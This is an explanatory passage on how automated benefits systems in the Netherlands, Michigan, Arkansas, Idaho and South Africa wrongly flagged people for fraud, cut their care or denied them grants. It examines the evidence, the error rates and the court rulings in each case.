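Officials gave the label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019. They rejected about two thirds of requests for personal plans because of it, often without a second official checking the decision. A common reason was that a parent was late to report that her childcare had stopped.

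The government later checked a random sample of the labels and found that 94 per cent were unjustified by current standards, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parent the grounds. This does not show that 94 per cent of these parents had acted in good faith, although most of them may have.

Amnesty International reports that the authority automatically applied the label to anyone it considered a fraudster who had to repay more than €3,000. The Dutch House of Representatives, which Amnesty cites for this, describes only a proposal. A February 2016 memo suggested labelling all parents with childcare debts above €3,000, without any verification, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. What happened to the proposal is unknown. A later memo confirms that the authority used some financial threshold, and that this was one reason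 the label fell mostly on people with childcare debts. Any such threshold would penalise low-income parents twice, because the all-or-nothing rule had already given them the largest debts.

### The risk classification model

In 2013 the department also began using a machine-learned model to score new applications, and changes to existing ones, from 0 to 1 according to the estimated risk that they were incorrect. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on how the department used applicants' nationality, examined the model. The model did not estimate whether a parent had acted deliberately.

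Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare. Each month the software scored the waiting applications and ranked them by total points. An application needed to score on several indicators to rank near the top.

The department called the model self-learning because it could improve as staff added new examples. Amnesty describes the model as making changes to itself that nobody programmed. But the data protection authority obtained eight scorecards dating from March 2016 to April 2019, which suggests that the model changed in steps, when staff retrained it. Retraining could add or remove indicators.

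One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The department's director said that lacking it increased the score but could not produce a high score by itself. The model counted dual nationals as Dutch if one of their nationalities was Dutch, and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The department said it had used the indicator since 2013, but surviving records confirm its use only from March 2016 to October 2018.

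Nationality was a poor proxy for entitlement. Foreign parents can receive the benefit if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, which for EU citizens means registering with a municipality. The model had no indicator for either condition, so it gave extra points to foreign parents whether or not they met the legal requirements. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using nationality in this way was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. The model stopped using nationality in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors, not because anyone at the department had decided it was unfair.

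The authority reached the same conclusion about the use of nationality in searches for organised fraud. In one example from Amnesty, officials responded to a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals by investigating all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the department's handling of nationality data, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable.

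If the model selected Lotte's application, an official would review it by hand. The official could not see which indicators had produced the score, so they had no specific concern to check or rule out. The department could hold back the new payment during the review, and would usually ask Lotte for documents. If the official approved the application, Lotte would receive the money along with any arrears.

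### How much of the harm came from the model?

Amnesty argues that the model amounted to racial profiling, and that the nationality indicator shows the people who designed or used the model believed foreigners were more likely to cheat. This is plausible, especially given the searches by nationality, but the indicator alone does not prove it. A model can give weight to nationality because of a pattern in its training examples, even if nobody involved holds that belief. Somebody still had to let the model use nationality, and the data protection authority did not need to establish anyone's beliefs to find the result discriminatory.

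The legal scholar Jan-Peter Loof accepts that the model profiled people by ethnicity but disputes its role in the wider scandal. *‘Toeslagenschandaal’ en ‘DUO-debacle’* (Loof, 2024) argues that the model checked applications before the department paid an advance, so it could help prevent the overpayments that led to large debts. The demand that families repay the whole benefit after they had spent it on childcare ruined them. Amnesty does not claim that the model caused all of the harm.

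Loof's argument is convincing for the largest debts. The all-or-nothing rule was in use four years before the model, and the department picked out the parents in CAF 11 because of the agency they used, not their scores. The model also seems to have selected relatively few applications. One employee said that it sent the 100 highest-scoring applications for review, apparently each month, which would be about 1,200 a year in a scheme with roughly 583,000 households. The department said instead that it reviewed all applications scoring above 0.8 and some of the highest below that, so the true number may have been larger.

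But the two systems were not completely separate. In February 2014 the anti-fraud managers decided to use the CAF team's files as a source for risk selection. The team also sometimes checked whether many of an agency's clients had high risk scores. A score that included nationality could therefore strengthen the suspicion against a whole group of parents. Still, removing the model would have left the all-or-nothing rule, the group investigations and the malice label in place.

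### Were parents of foreign origin more likely to be accused?

Parents who suspected discrimination had little chance of proving it by themselves. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens (the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights) explains that parents who managed to see their files could often tell that the department had checked them, but not why. Courts mainly examined the written reasons for a decision and did not ask whether the department had selected people in a discriminatory way.

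The Institute therefore used the department's own data for 2014 and 2018 to compare parents of foreign and Dutch origin. Its 2022 report, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, covered checks, the malice label and a database of fraud signals, so it measured much more than the risk model. According to the trade publication Nextens, parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to be seen as potential fraudsters. That ratio does not show how common such suspicion was in either group.

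The Institute also cites Statistics Netherlands, which found that almost half of the applicants the government had recognised as victims were born abroad. Income may explain part of this, since low-income parents received the largest benefits and faced the largest repayments. However, discrimination law also covers rules that are neutral on paper but particularly disadvantage one group without good justification.

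Because of the findings, when a parent complained to the Institute, the tax authority now had to prove that it had not discriminated against her. In four rulings from 2023 and 2024, the Institute found indirect discrimination. Loof, who chaired the panel for the first three, explains that the criteria used to select these parents were neutral and justified, and that a check did little harm by itself. The department's severe treatment of parents once it found an error was unlawful because it affected parents of foreign origin disproportionately often.

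### How many parents were affected?

There is no exact count of the parents treated as fraudsters, and the available figures measure different things. In CAF 11 alone, the department decided to stop payments to about 302 parents. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report covered 232 families, and the government later counted 287 parents when it paid compensation. A much larger group, 25,000 to 35,000 people, received the malice label, but that figure excludes parents who had to repay a full year's benefit without receiving the label.

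Amnesty International reported that about 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims by mid-2021. This count leaves out victims who did not seek help and may include some people whom the department had treated correctly, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of tens of thousands of families.

### What the second inquiry added

The 2020 committee concentrated on ministers and senior officials. Its task did not include parliament's own role or the use of blacklists and nationality in risk profiles. A second committee investigated these subjects and fraud policy across the benefits and social security systems. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), followed 40 public hearings and blamed all three branches of government.

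Parliament had passed poor laws and then failed to repair them. Those laws made individuals responsible for getting complicated information right, blurred the difference between mistakes and fraud, and raised the penalties for both. The committee also found that MPs and journalists had helped create the demand for tougher policy. MPs sometimes tried to protect parents. In November 2010 the House asked the government to reclaim money from fraudulent childminding agencies instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. Ministers replied that the law made parents responsible and that parents could take the agency to court, but the agency, De Appelbloesem, had already been bankrupt for six months.

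The second committee criticised the cabinet for cutting budgets without deciding what work agencies should stop doing. It found that the cuts had encouraged the use of business cases, which gave agencies a reason to look for more fraud "even where none existed". This went further than the 2020 report, which treated business cases mainly as a problem at the tax authority. The committee also found that government bodies had added to the harm by sharing unlawfully processed data and unsupported risk scores.

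It criticized the administrative courts for failing to protect people from these policies despite knowing how severely they were affected. It recommended moving the highest administrative court out of the Council of State and into the ordinary judiciary. It also wanted parliament to abolish the benefits system, and warned that similar scandals could follow without changes.

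## How did Michigan's system find fraud without proof?

Robodebt estimated how much people had earned. Software in the US state of Michigan often made a similar estimate, then added a guess about what people had intended. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs and asks them every two weeks about work and earnings. By law, it can treat an overpayment as fraud only if the person caused it through an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a program called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find fraud. MiDAS could detect mismatches in records but could not determine whether anyone had meant to mislead.

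The fullest account of how Michigan's system worked comes from a federal lawsuit by five former claimants, especially the *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

### How a case began

Employers reported each worker's pay by quarter. If someone received wages and benefits in the same quarter, MiDAS flagged the claim. This overlap is often innocent, because people claim benefits until they find a job. The agency asked the employer for a weekly breakdown, and if none came, MiDAS divided the quarter's pay equally among its 13 weeks, a method officials called income spreading.

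Suppose Ray collects US$300 a week in benefits for the first six weeks of the year, then works the remaining seven weeks of the quarter at $1,300 a week. His employer reports $9,100 for the quarter, which MiDAS averages over all 13 weeks to get $700 a week. If that is enough to cancel his benefit, the software calculates an overpayment of $1,800. Like Tom under Robodebt, Ray owes nothing.

Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, alleged that this happened to her. In its notice, the agency stated that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

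Other cases began when a former employer objected to a claim, for example by saying that the worker had quit. A staff member could then open an investigation. Judge Alice Batchelder, who dissented in part from the federal appeals court's decision, wrote that the agency accepted such objections without question (Sixth Circuit, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

MiDAS searched six years of old claims, so it flagged many people who had stopped receiving benefits long before. It also sometimes lacked data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing information into the system.

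### How silence became fraud

MiDAS next sent the person a questionnaire. Its title referred to "possible ineligibility or disqualification", and the word "fraud" did not appear. The first question was whether the person had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. Answering "no" made no difference. The second was why they believed they had been entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers. The software applied fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, to the response:

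| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Needed the money; someone else reported for them; someone else filed the claim | Fraud |
| Had not yet received their pay; reported pay after deductions; did not understand how to report; thought the employer reported for them | Overpayment by mistake |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |
| No reply within 10 days (online) or 14 days (by post) | Fraud |

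None of the answers let a person say that they had met the conditions for the benefit. Ray could truthfully have answered that he needed the money, as most unemployed people do, and MiDAS would have recorded that he had committed fraud. To avoid this, he would have had to choose "Other" without knowing that his choice mattered.

Most people whom the software found guilty probably never returned the questionnaire. The US Department of Labor examined a set of these findings in 2015 and reported that most of them resulted from this failure to respond. Under Robodebt, not responding could leave a person with a debt, but in Michigan it also led to a finding that they had lied. People fail to answer letters for many reasons, and the agency's own actions had added several more.

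Claimants who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email that asked them to check their online account and did not mention fraud or even eligibility. Everyone else got a letter at their last known address, which could be years out of date. When the post office returned letters, the agency did not correct its records, and MiDAS kept sending letters to the same address. The notices that announced a finding of fraud were also confusing. Two had the same title but different contents, and neither explained why the agency thought the person had acted intentionally. The state's auditor found that staff answered fewer than 10 per cent of calls to the phone number on the notices.

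Some claimants had a chance to respond. They were responsible for keeping their contact details current, and Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, admitted deleting the agency's emails. Someone opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. But even if she ignored the questionnaire on purpose, that would not have shown she lied about why she left her job.

### What human staff added

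Staff could take over at almost any stage, but they applied the same logic trees as the software. The agency sent Michelle Davison's questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived. She later gave a homeless shelter as her new address, but the agency never resent the questionnaire. In January 2015 it found that she had committed fraud. An examiner swore that he had decided the case himself, with his manager's approval. Davison won a late appeal in 2017.

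The agency estimated that only about 14.8 per cent of its fraud findings might have been fully automatic. Its later review classed 64 per cent of the findings it examined as resolved by computer, presumably using a broader definition. Whether a person or a computer decided made little difference in Davison's case, because the examiner had no more evidence of intent than the software did.

CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the software. Michigan later banned fraud findings that rest solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

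### Penalties and collection

A finding of fraud made the debt much larger. The penalty was twice the overpayment for amounts under $500, and usually four times for amounts of $500 or more. Ray would owe the supposed overpayment of $1,800 plus a penalty of $7,200, and the total would grow by 1 per cent a month. Stephen Geskey, an agency official, testified that this was the highest penalty in the country and that most states charged 10 to 15 per cent.

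If a person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. It could then order state and federal tax refunds to be intercepted, and the agency could take part of the person's wages. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, lost $5,983.71 this way between May 2014 and July 2016. According to WDET's *Levin* (2016), federal officials reported that the system had flagged nearly 30,000 people in 2014 and 2015 and penalised them a total of $57 million. That is about $1,900 each, far less than the bills in the lawsuit, so the total may count money taken rather than money demanded.

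Some claimants lost their homes or went bankrupt, as Carr describes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency sent files involving fraud to the state attorney general's office, which could ask the bankruptcy court not to discharge the debt. The staff who prepared those files did not check whether the fraud finding was valid. Cole and Mendyk signed judgments admitting fraud while in bankruptcy, though Mendyk maintained that she had reported a wrong amount by mistake. The state also brought criminal cases, and in July 2017 it dropped charges against 186 people.

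### Did the agency design MiDAS to raise money?

The agency's penalty and interest account grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to about $155 million in October 2016, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2016). The site is partisan, but its follow-up report (2017) attributed the figures to the legislature's fiscal agency. Legislators moved $10 million of this money into the state budget. Batchelder wrote that the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while the agency used MiDAS. This is probably the same increase. If so, it took about five years, not the 22 months in which MiDAS decided fraud cases.

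Some of that money came from people who had done something wrong. In 2017 the agency said it was refunding $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed. Democratic legislators complained that the agency had not properly explained the figure, but even if it was too low, much of the account probably came from other penalties and interest.

Michigan had a financial motive. Carr reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors had criticised it for failing to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. In a Guardian report copied by the AI Incident Database, a lawyer for claimants accused the state of "balancing the books on the backs of Michigan's poorest and jobless". IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* links the defence of MiDAS against internal warnings to the "surplus money" it generated.

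The district court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC* quotes CSG's advice that the agency should reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they considered it too punitive. CSG also suggested removing questionnaire answers that led to findings of an innocent mistake. But CSG wanted the form to state clearly that it concerned fraud and to include the amount at stake. The agency's new form did neither, and it also left out the old form's warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

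The agency received advice to find more fraud and then adopted a form that made such findings easier, but this does not show that anyone chose the logic trees to bring in penalties. No document has emerged in Michigan comparable to the Dutch tax authority's written target of €25 million a year.

Geskey testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that nobody had acted on it. It is unclear whether he gave this advice to Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, or to her predecessor. Moffett-Massey turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a federal official warned her that an automated system could not make these decisions. She replied that the agency had found no such limit in the rules, according to the district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.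 In November, the Department of Labor formally found that the practice had violated federal law.

### Why the published error rates differ

Published error rates for MiDAS include 93, 85 and about 70 per cent. All come from the agency's reviews of its own findings, but the rates cover different cases.

| Reversal rate | Cases covered | Findings reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | First group of computer-made findings, reviewed by late 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 |
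| 85% | All computer-resolved findings that people had not appealed | 40,195 | About 34,200 |
| 44% | Unappealed findings that the computer had referred to an investigator | 22,589 | About 9,900 |
| About 70% | All unappealed findings | 62,784 | About 44,000 |

The last three rows come from the agency's final review, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. The 93 per cent figure became the best known because it came first, but it left out cases with staff involvement, where the agency later reversed fewer findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) wrongly applied the 85 per cent figure to all 62,784 cases. The best single figure for the whole system is about 70 per cent, though it excludes the 4,955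 cases that went to appeal. People had appealed only about 7 per cent of the findings, so a low appeal rate is poor evidence that decisions are correct.

A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person owed nothing, and the agency said that most people whose cases it reversed had been overpaid without intending fraud. Its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), makes this claim harder to accept. Of the cases involving staff that it had reversed by then, 72 per cent had relied on averaged wages. Reviewers reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. As under Robodebt, an average alone could not prove an overpayment, so nobody had established which of these people owed anything.

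The number of people is also uncertain. The agency counted 49,910, while the district court referred to 67,740 individuals. The court's figure probably counts findings rather than people, because it almost exactly matches the total of appealed and unappealed cases, and some people had more than one finding.

The reviews resulted partly from *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal lawsuit filed in April 2015. In the settlement, the agency agreed to re-examine the automated findings, send fraud notices by post as well as email, and delay collection during appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Reviewers overturned every finding that had relied on a failure to respond.

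### The state case: Bauserman

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 for fraud. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it returned the money.

He and other claimants sued the agency for damages, arguing that it had taken their property without due process, meaning proper notice and a chance to be heard. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices ruled that people can seek damages when the state violates their rights under its constitution. The exceptions are when the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or when another branch already provides an adequate remedy, and neither applied here. Two of the dissenting justices argued that only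 the legislature can create a right to damages. The majority did not decide whether the agency had violated the constitution, and the parties settled three months later for $20 million.

A judge approved the settlement in January 2024 for about 3,200 people, who were due to receive more than they had lost, according to Bridge Michigan. It left out most of the people MiDAS had accused, because an earlier ruling had limited eligibility to those from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. Claimants had only six months to sue after their first loss (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). MiDAS had been running for 17 months by that March date. Mendyk, who began losing money in May 2014, would have been too late to claim.

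### The federal case: Cahoo

Cahoo, Mendyk, Cole, Davison and a fifth claimant sued agency officials and contractors in federal court in 2017. In 2020 the judge, David Lawson, refused to let them represent everyone MiDAS had accused. He saw strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures had failed basic requirements of due process, but whether people had received notice varied from case to case. He thought a class action might have worked for people found guilty solely because they had not replied. However, the plaintiffs he considered in that group had not listed this claim when they filed for bankruptcy, which made them unsuitable representatives.

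The contractors were CSG and FAST Enterprises, which had built the software. They argued that the agency had made all the decisions and that MiDAS did not use artificial intelligence. Lawson replied that the plaintiffs were complaining about rigid rules, not AI, and allowed the claims against both companies to continue.

In June 2023 the appeals court ruled two to one that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune. Officials are liable for damages only if they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. The four remaining plaintiffs had lost money months or years after the notices and had an opportunity to appeal in between, and the majority found no earlier case that clearly condemned such a procedure. The majority called MiDAS hard to defend as policy but did not decide whether its questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional. Batchelder, dissenting, would have let a jury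 hear the case. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending when the court ruled.

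## How did formulas cut care and deny grants with no fraud alleged?

Automated benefits systems in Arkansas, Idaho, South Africa and Indiana seriously harmed people without any allegation of fraud. Figures for this harm are less certain than in the fraud cases. Australia had to count Robodebt's false debts to refund them, but a state that pays too little may never work out what it should have paid.

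### How Arkansas set hours of care

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, covers nursing homes, and states can also use it to pay for care at home. Arkansas's home care programme, ARChoices, pays carers to help elderly and disabled people wash, dress, eat and use the toilet. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a 2017 guide by the lawyers who challenged the state's formula, cites official estimates that each participant costs about $18,000 a year in total, compared with about $50,000 in an institution.

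Until 2016, a nurse visited each person, asked questions and decided how many hours of care to give. From January 2016, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but software set the hours. The software used about 60 of the answers to sort people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The method, known as Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), groups people who are likely to use similar amounts of care.

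The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. Objectivity was a reasonable aim, since two nurses can reach different conclusions about the same person. But the formula could magnify small differences in judgment. Nurses scored many abilities from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence), and might well hesitate between 3 (limited assistance) and 4 (extensive assistance). For some people, a one-point difference on one question changed their group and cut their care by dozens of hours a month. Nurses could no longer change a result they thought was wrong.

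Sorting people correctly would not have guaranteed them enough care either. The method estimates how much care one group needs relative to another, and the state chooses the actual hours. If three groups need care in the ratio 1:2:3, the state could give them 10, 20 and 30 hours a week, or 15, 30 and 45. Both fit the ratio, but the first provides a third less care. According to Legal Aid, Arkansas admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to choose the hours.

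The state therefore used the number of hours set for a person's group as a proxy for the care that person needed. The hours could be wrong for anyone whose needs were unusual for their group, and for a whole group if the state had set its hours too low.

### Who lost hours

In May 2016 the state found that the new method had cut hours for about 4,000 people, or 47 per cent of those in the programme. This does not prove that the cuts were wrong, because any method that evened out inconsistent decisions would lower some people's hours. But the state had no data on how large the cuts were or who had suffered most.

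About 100 people went to Legal Aid for help within a year. Most had been receiving at least 40 hours of care a week and had lost between 20 and 60 per cent of them. People with large cuts had the most reason to call a lawyer, so the group was not a representative sample. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

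Some cuts resulted from mistakes in the software. The Markup (2020) reports that the company running it had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the care hours of hundreds of people. The company admitted coding cerebral palsy wrongly. The omission of diabetes was more disputed, because the company had used an existing version of the formula that left it out. Brant Fries, the researcher who developed the method, did not consider this an error, but he reported to the state that it had disadvantaged about 19 per cent of beneficiaries, which could have been around 1,500 people in a programme capped at 8,176.

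Fries discovered the mistakes during a lawsuit, when he worked out one plaintiff's group himself and his answer differed from the software's. The state's staff were unlikely to have noticed them. The official in charge of the programme and several senior colleagues testified that they did not understand the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

### What the courts decided in *Ledgerwood*

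Legal Aid won that first lawsuit, in federal court, in November 2016. The state then changed the notices it sent to people whose hours it was cutting, but kept using the formula. In January 2017 seven beneficiaries sued in state court, in the case known as *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They alleged that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent. According to Midpage's digest of the case, the harms they described included going without food, staying in soiled clothing and missing treatments.

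The trial judge temporarily barred the state from reassessing the seven plaintiffs and reducing their hours. The state appealed, and in November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order. It agreed that the plaintiffs faced harm that money could not repair and were likely to win, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule, because the required advance notice to the public had not explained the nature and significance of the change. Griffen did not rule that the hours were too low, and proper notice could have made the same formula lawful.

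To move faster, state officials proposed an emergency rule, which a legislative body approved the same week, according to Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned that order in 2019.

By then Arkansas had switched to a different system. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who had fought the formula, states that the replacement system classed 30 per cent of people in the programme as ineligible for any care. Some of them may not have qualified, but the figure is a reason not to assume that dropping one bad formula solves the problem.

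### How Idaho built its budget formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities gives each person a yearly budget for care instead of a number of hours. In 2011 the state used a new formula to reduce many of these budgets. In *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017), Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said people were losing 20 or 30 per cent at once. When they asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, it replied that the formula was a trade secret. A court soon ordered the state to disclose it.

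The formula starts with a fixed amount, which the state called the constant, and adds or subtracts money for each answer in an assessment:

*budget = constant + adjustment for answer 1 + adjustment for answer 2 + …*

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a plaintiff called K.C. The software started with her constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94. Other answers then raised or lowered that total. Her care plan for the year could not cost more than the final figure.

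The state chose the adjustments by analysing past assessments together with what Medicaid had paid for each person's care. Past spending on people with similar answers served as a proxy for what a person needed now. This proxy is imperfect even with good records, because if someone had gone without help when no carer was available, the low spending would have looked like low need. The American healthcare algorithm that underestimated black patients' needs failed for much the same reason.

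Idaho did not have good records. It began with 3,512 of them, from 2009 and 2010, and lost most of them along the way:

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| Original records | 3,512 |
| After removing plainly wrong records | About 2,212 |
| After removing records whose Medicaid number matched nobody | About 1,569 |
| After removing incomplete or unbelievable records | 998 |
| Records the statistical software could use | 733 |

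One of the unbelievable records gave a person's budget as $24 million. The state learned only later that the final loss, from 998 records to 733, happened because important assessment answers were missing.

The court wrote that the state had left 66 per cent of the original sample unused, and Eppink also put the loss at two thirds. That figure is correct only if the count starts after the first step. The state discarded 79 per cent of the full 3,512 records.

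The state argued that the remaining sample of 733 records was still large enough to be statistically significant. A sample that size can be large enough if records are lost at random, but these losses were uneven. The state's own analyst found that one region, around the city of Caldwell, had far too few records, probably because it had changed how it kept its database. If care cost more there, or if residents had different needs, the formula would not have reflected this properly. The judge also thought that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

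### Why the court found Idaho's formula unconstitutional

The state's own officials estimated that the formula gave too little to 10 to 15 per cent of people, or 360 to 540 of the about 3,600 in the programme. The state replied that the average person spent less than their budget, but that can be true while some people face serious shortages. For example, ten people might each have a budget of $30,000, when nine need $25,000 and the tenth needs $60,000. The average need is $28,500, which is below the average budget, but the tenth person can afford only half of the necessary care because the other nine cannot pass on their unused money.

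The people most at risk were therefore those who needed much more care than others with the same recorded answers. Human reviewers caught some of these cases until the state abolished the review process. They raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. People probably asked for a review when their budgets looked too low, so this figure is not the formula's overall error rate. But it suggests that reviewers with access to the file often saw a need that the formula had missed.

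The state knew it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not. It had never checked how many people received too little, or whether the formula was cutting budgets arbitrarily. A manager testified that the department had meant to test the formula regularly, but that lawyers had advised against testing or improving it during the lawsuit.

In March 2016, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula violated the constitutional guarantee of due process because it was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits in which they had a property right. He also found the appeals procedure inadequate. Winmill wrote that the court was "not requiring perfection" and ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly.

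The ruling went further than the one in Arkansas, because the formula's poor quality was part of the legal violation. It did not settle what a good formula would be, since the two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix the existing one. The state later agreed to finish a new budget system by 2020 but still had not done so in 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

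### How South Africa checked grant applicants

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It initially paid R350 a month and now pays R370, or about US$23. Since August 2022, applicants have qualified only if they have no more than R624 a month to live on.

The High Court judgment on the scheme, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), describes how the checks worked. Software compared each application with government records on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and identity. It also checked how much money had entered the applicant's bank account that month. Under rules adopted in April 2022, the bank check prevailed if it conflicted with the government records. The rules also required people to apply online, although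 many of the poorest South Africans lack a smartphone or internet access.

Money received was a proxy for income, which was a proxy for whether people could support themselves. The two organisations that brought the case, the Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, argued that the bank check could not show why money had arrived. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received on someone else's behalf.

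The check could also count the same money twice within a household. Suppose Thandi and her brother Sipho have no income. Their uncle sends Thandi R700 to feed them both for the month, and she forwards it to Sipho to buy the food. That is R350 each, below the limit of R624. But R700 has entered each of their accounts, so both fail the check. If they had received the R700 in cash, both would have passed. The check was therefore most likely to refuse people who relied on irregular help from relatives and moved it through a bank, while failing to detect the income of people who earned wages in cash.

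The problem with the government records was that they were out of date, like the tax database that still listed Mara's old job. The judgment cites a 2021 report by SALDRU, a South African research unit, which found that the employment data were more than one to two years old. Because people there often move in and out of work, the report estimated that the checks wrongly rejected about 35 per cent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The report projected this figure from the age of the data rather than counting individual cases, and it predates the 2022 rules. At the appeal in August 2026, the organisations cited a similar error rate of 33 per cent (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

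### Was the real target the budget?

Between March and April 2022, when the new rules took effect, the number of approved applicants fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Gaffley attributes the fall to the updated digital process. Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the approval rate was about 69 per cent in both months. This suggests that the immediate drop came mainly from fewer people applying, whether because of the online form, the lower income limit of R350 that applied at first, or something else. By March 2023 applications had recovered to 14 million, but the government approved only 8.3 million, or 59 per cent.

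The government estimated that 18.3 million people of the right age had incomes below the limit. Paying all of them R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year. The budget for 2024/25 was R33.6 billion, enough for roughly 8 million people. Even a perfect income check would have approved far more people than the government could pay.

The organisations argued that officials had closed this gap by making the grant hard to get. They said the National Treasury, which controls the budget, pressed the social development department to adopt barriers that reduced the number of recipients, then used the lower number to justify a smaller budget. The Treasury did cut the budget from R44 billion to R36 billion after approvals fell. The judge, Leonard Twala, seems to have accepted much of this argument. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* that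 Twala thought the system was designed to keep people out. If so, better bank data would not have solved the problem, because refusing eligible people helped the programme stay within its budget.

The Treasury defended the checks as a way to prevent fraud, waste and mistaken payments in a very large scheme. It called the bank check an "invaluable reform" and argued that no other method could prove an individual's income as reliably. Officials cannot interview everyone when there are 14 million applications, so some automatic check is probably unavoidable. This is a good argument for using bank data to decide whom to question, but a weaker one for letting a deposit alone decide an application, especially since applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal. The government conceded in court that its appeals were too narrow.

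### What the High Court held, and the appeal

On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the grant's rules unconstitutional, including, Gaffley notes, those authorising automatic bank and database checks. Business Day (2025) reports that the court also rejected the government's broad reading of "income" and "financial support". The court required the government to accept applications in person and to let people present new evidence on appeal. Fasken (2025), a law firm, adds that the government had to fix late and missing payments to people it had already approved, and plan gradual increases in the grant and the income limit.

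The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury warned of costs of up to R139 billion a year. The department had estimated R60 billion after the 2025 judgment. The judges questioned whether online applications unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough.

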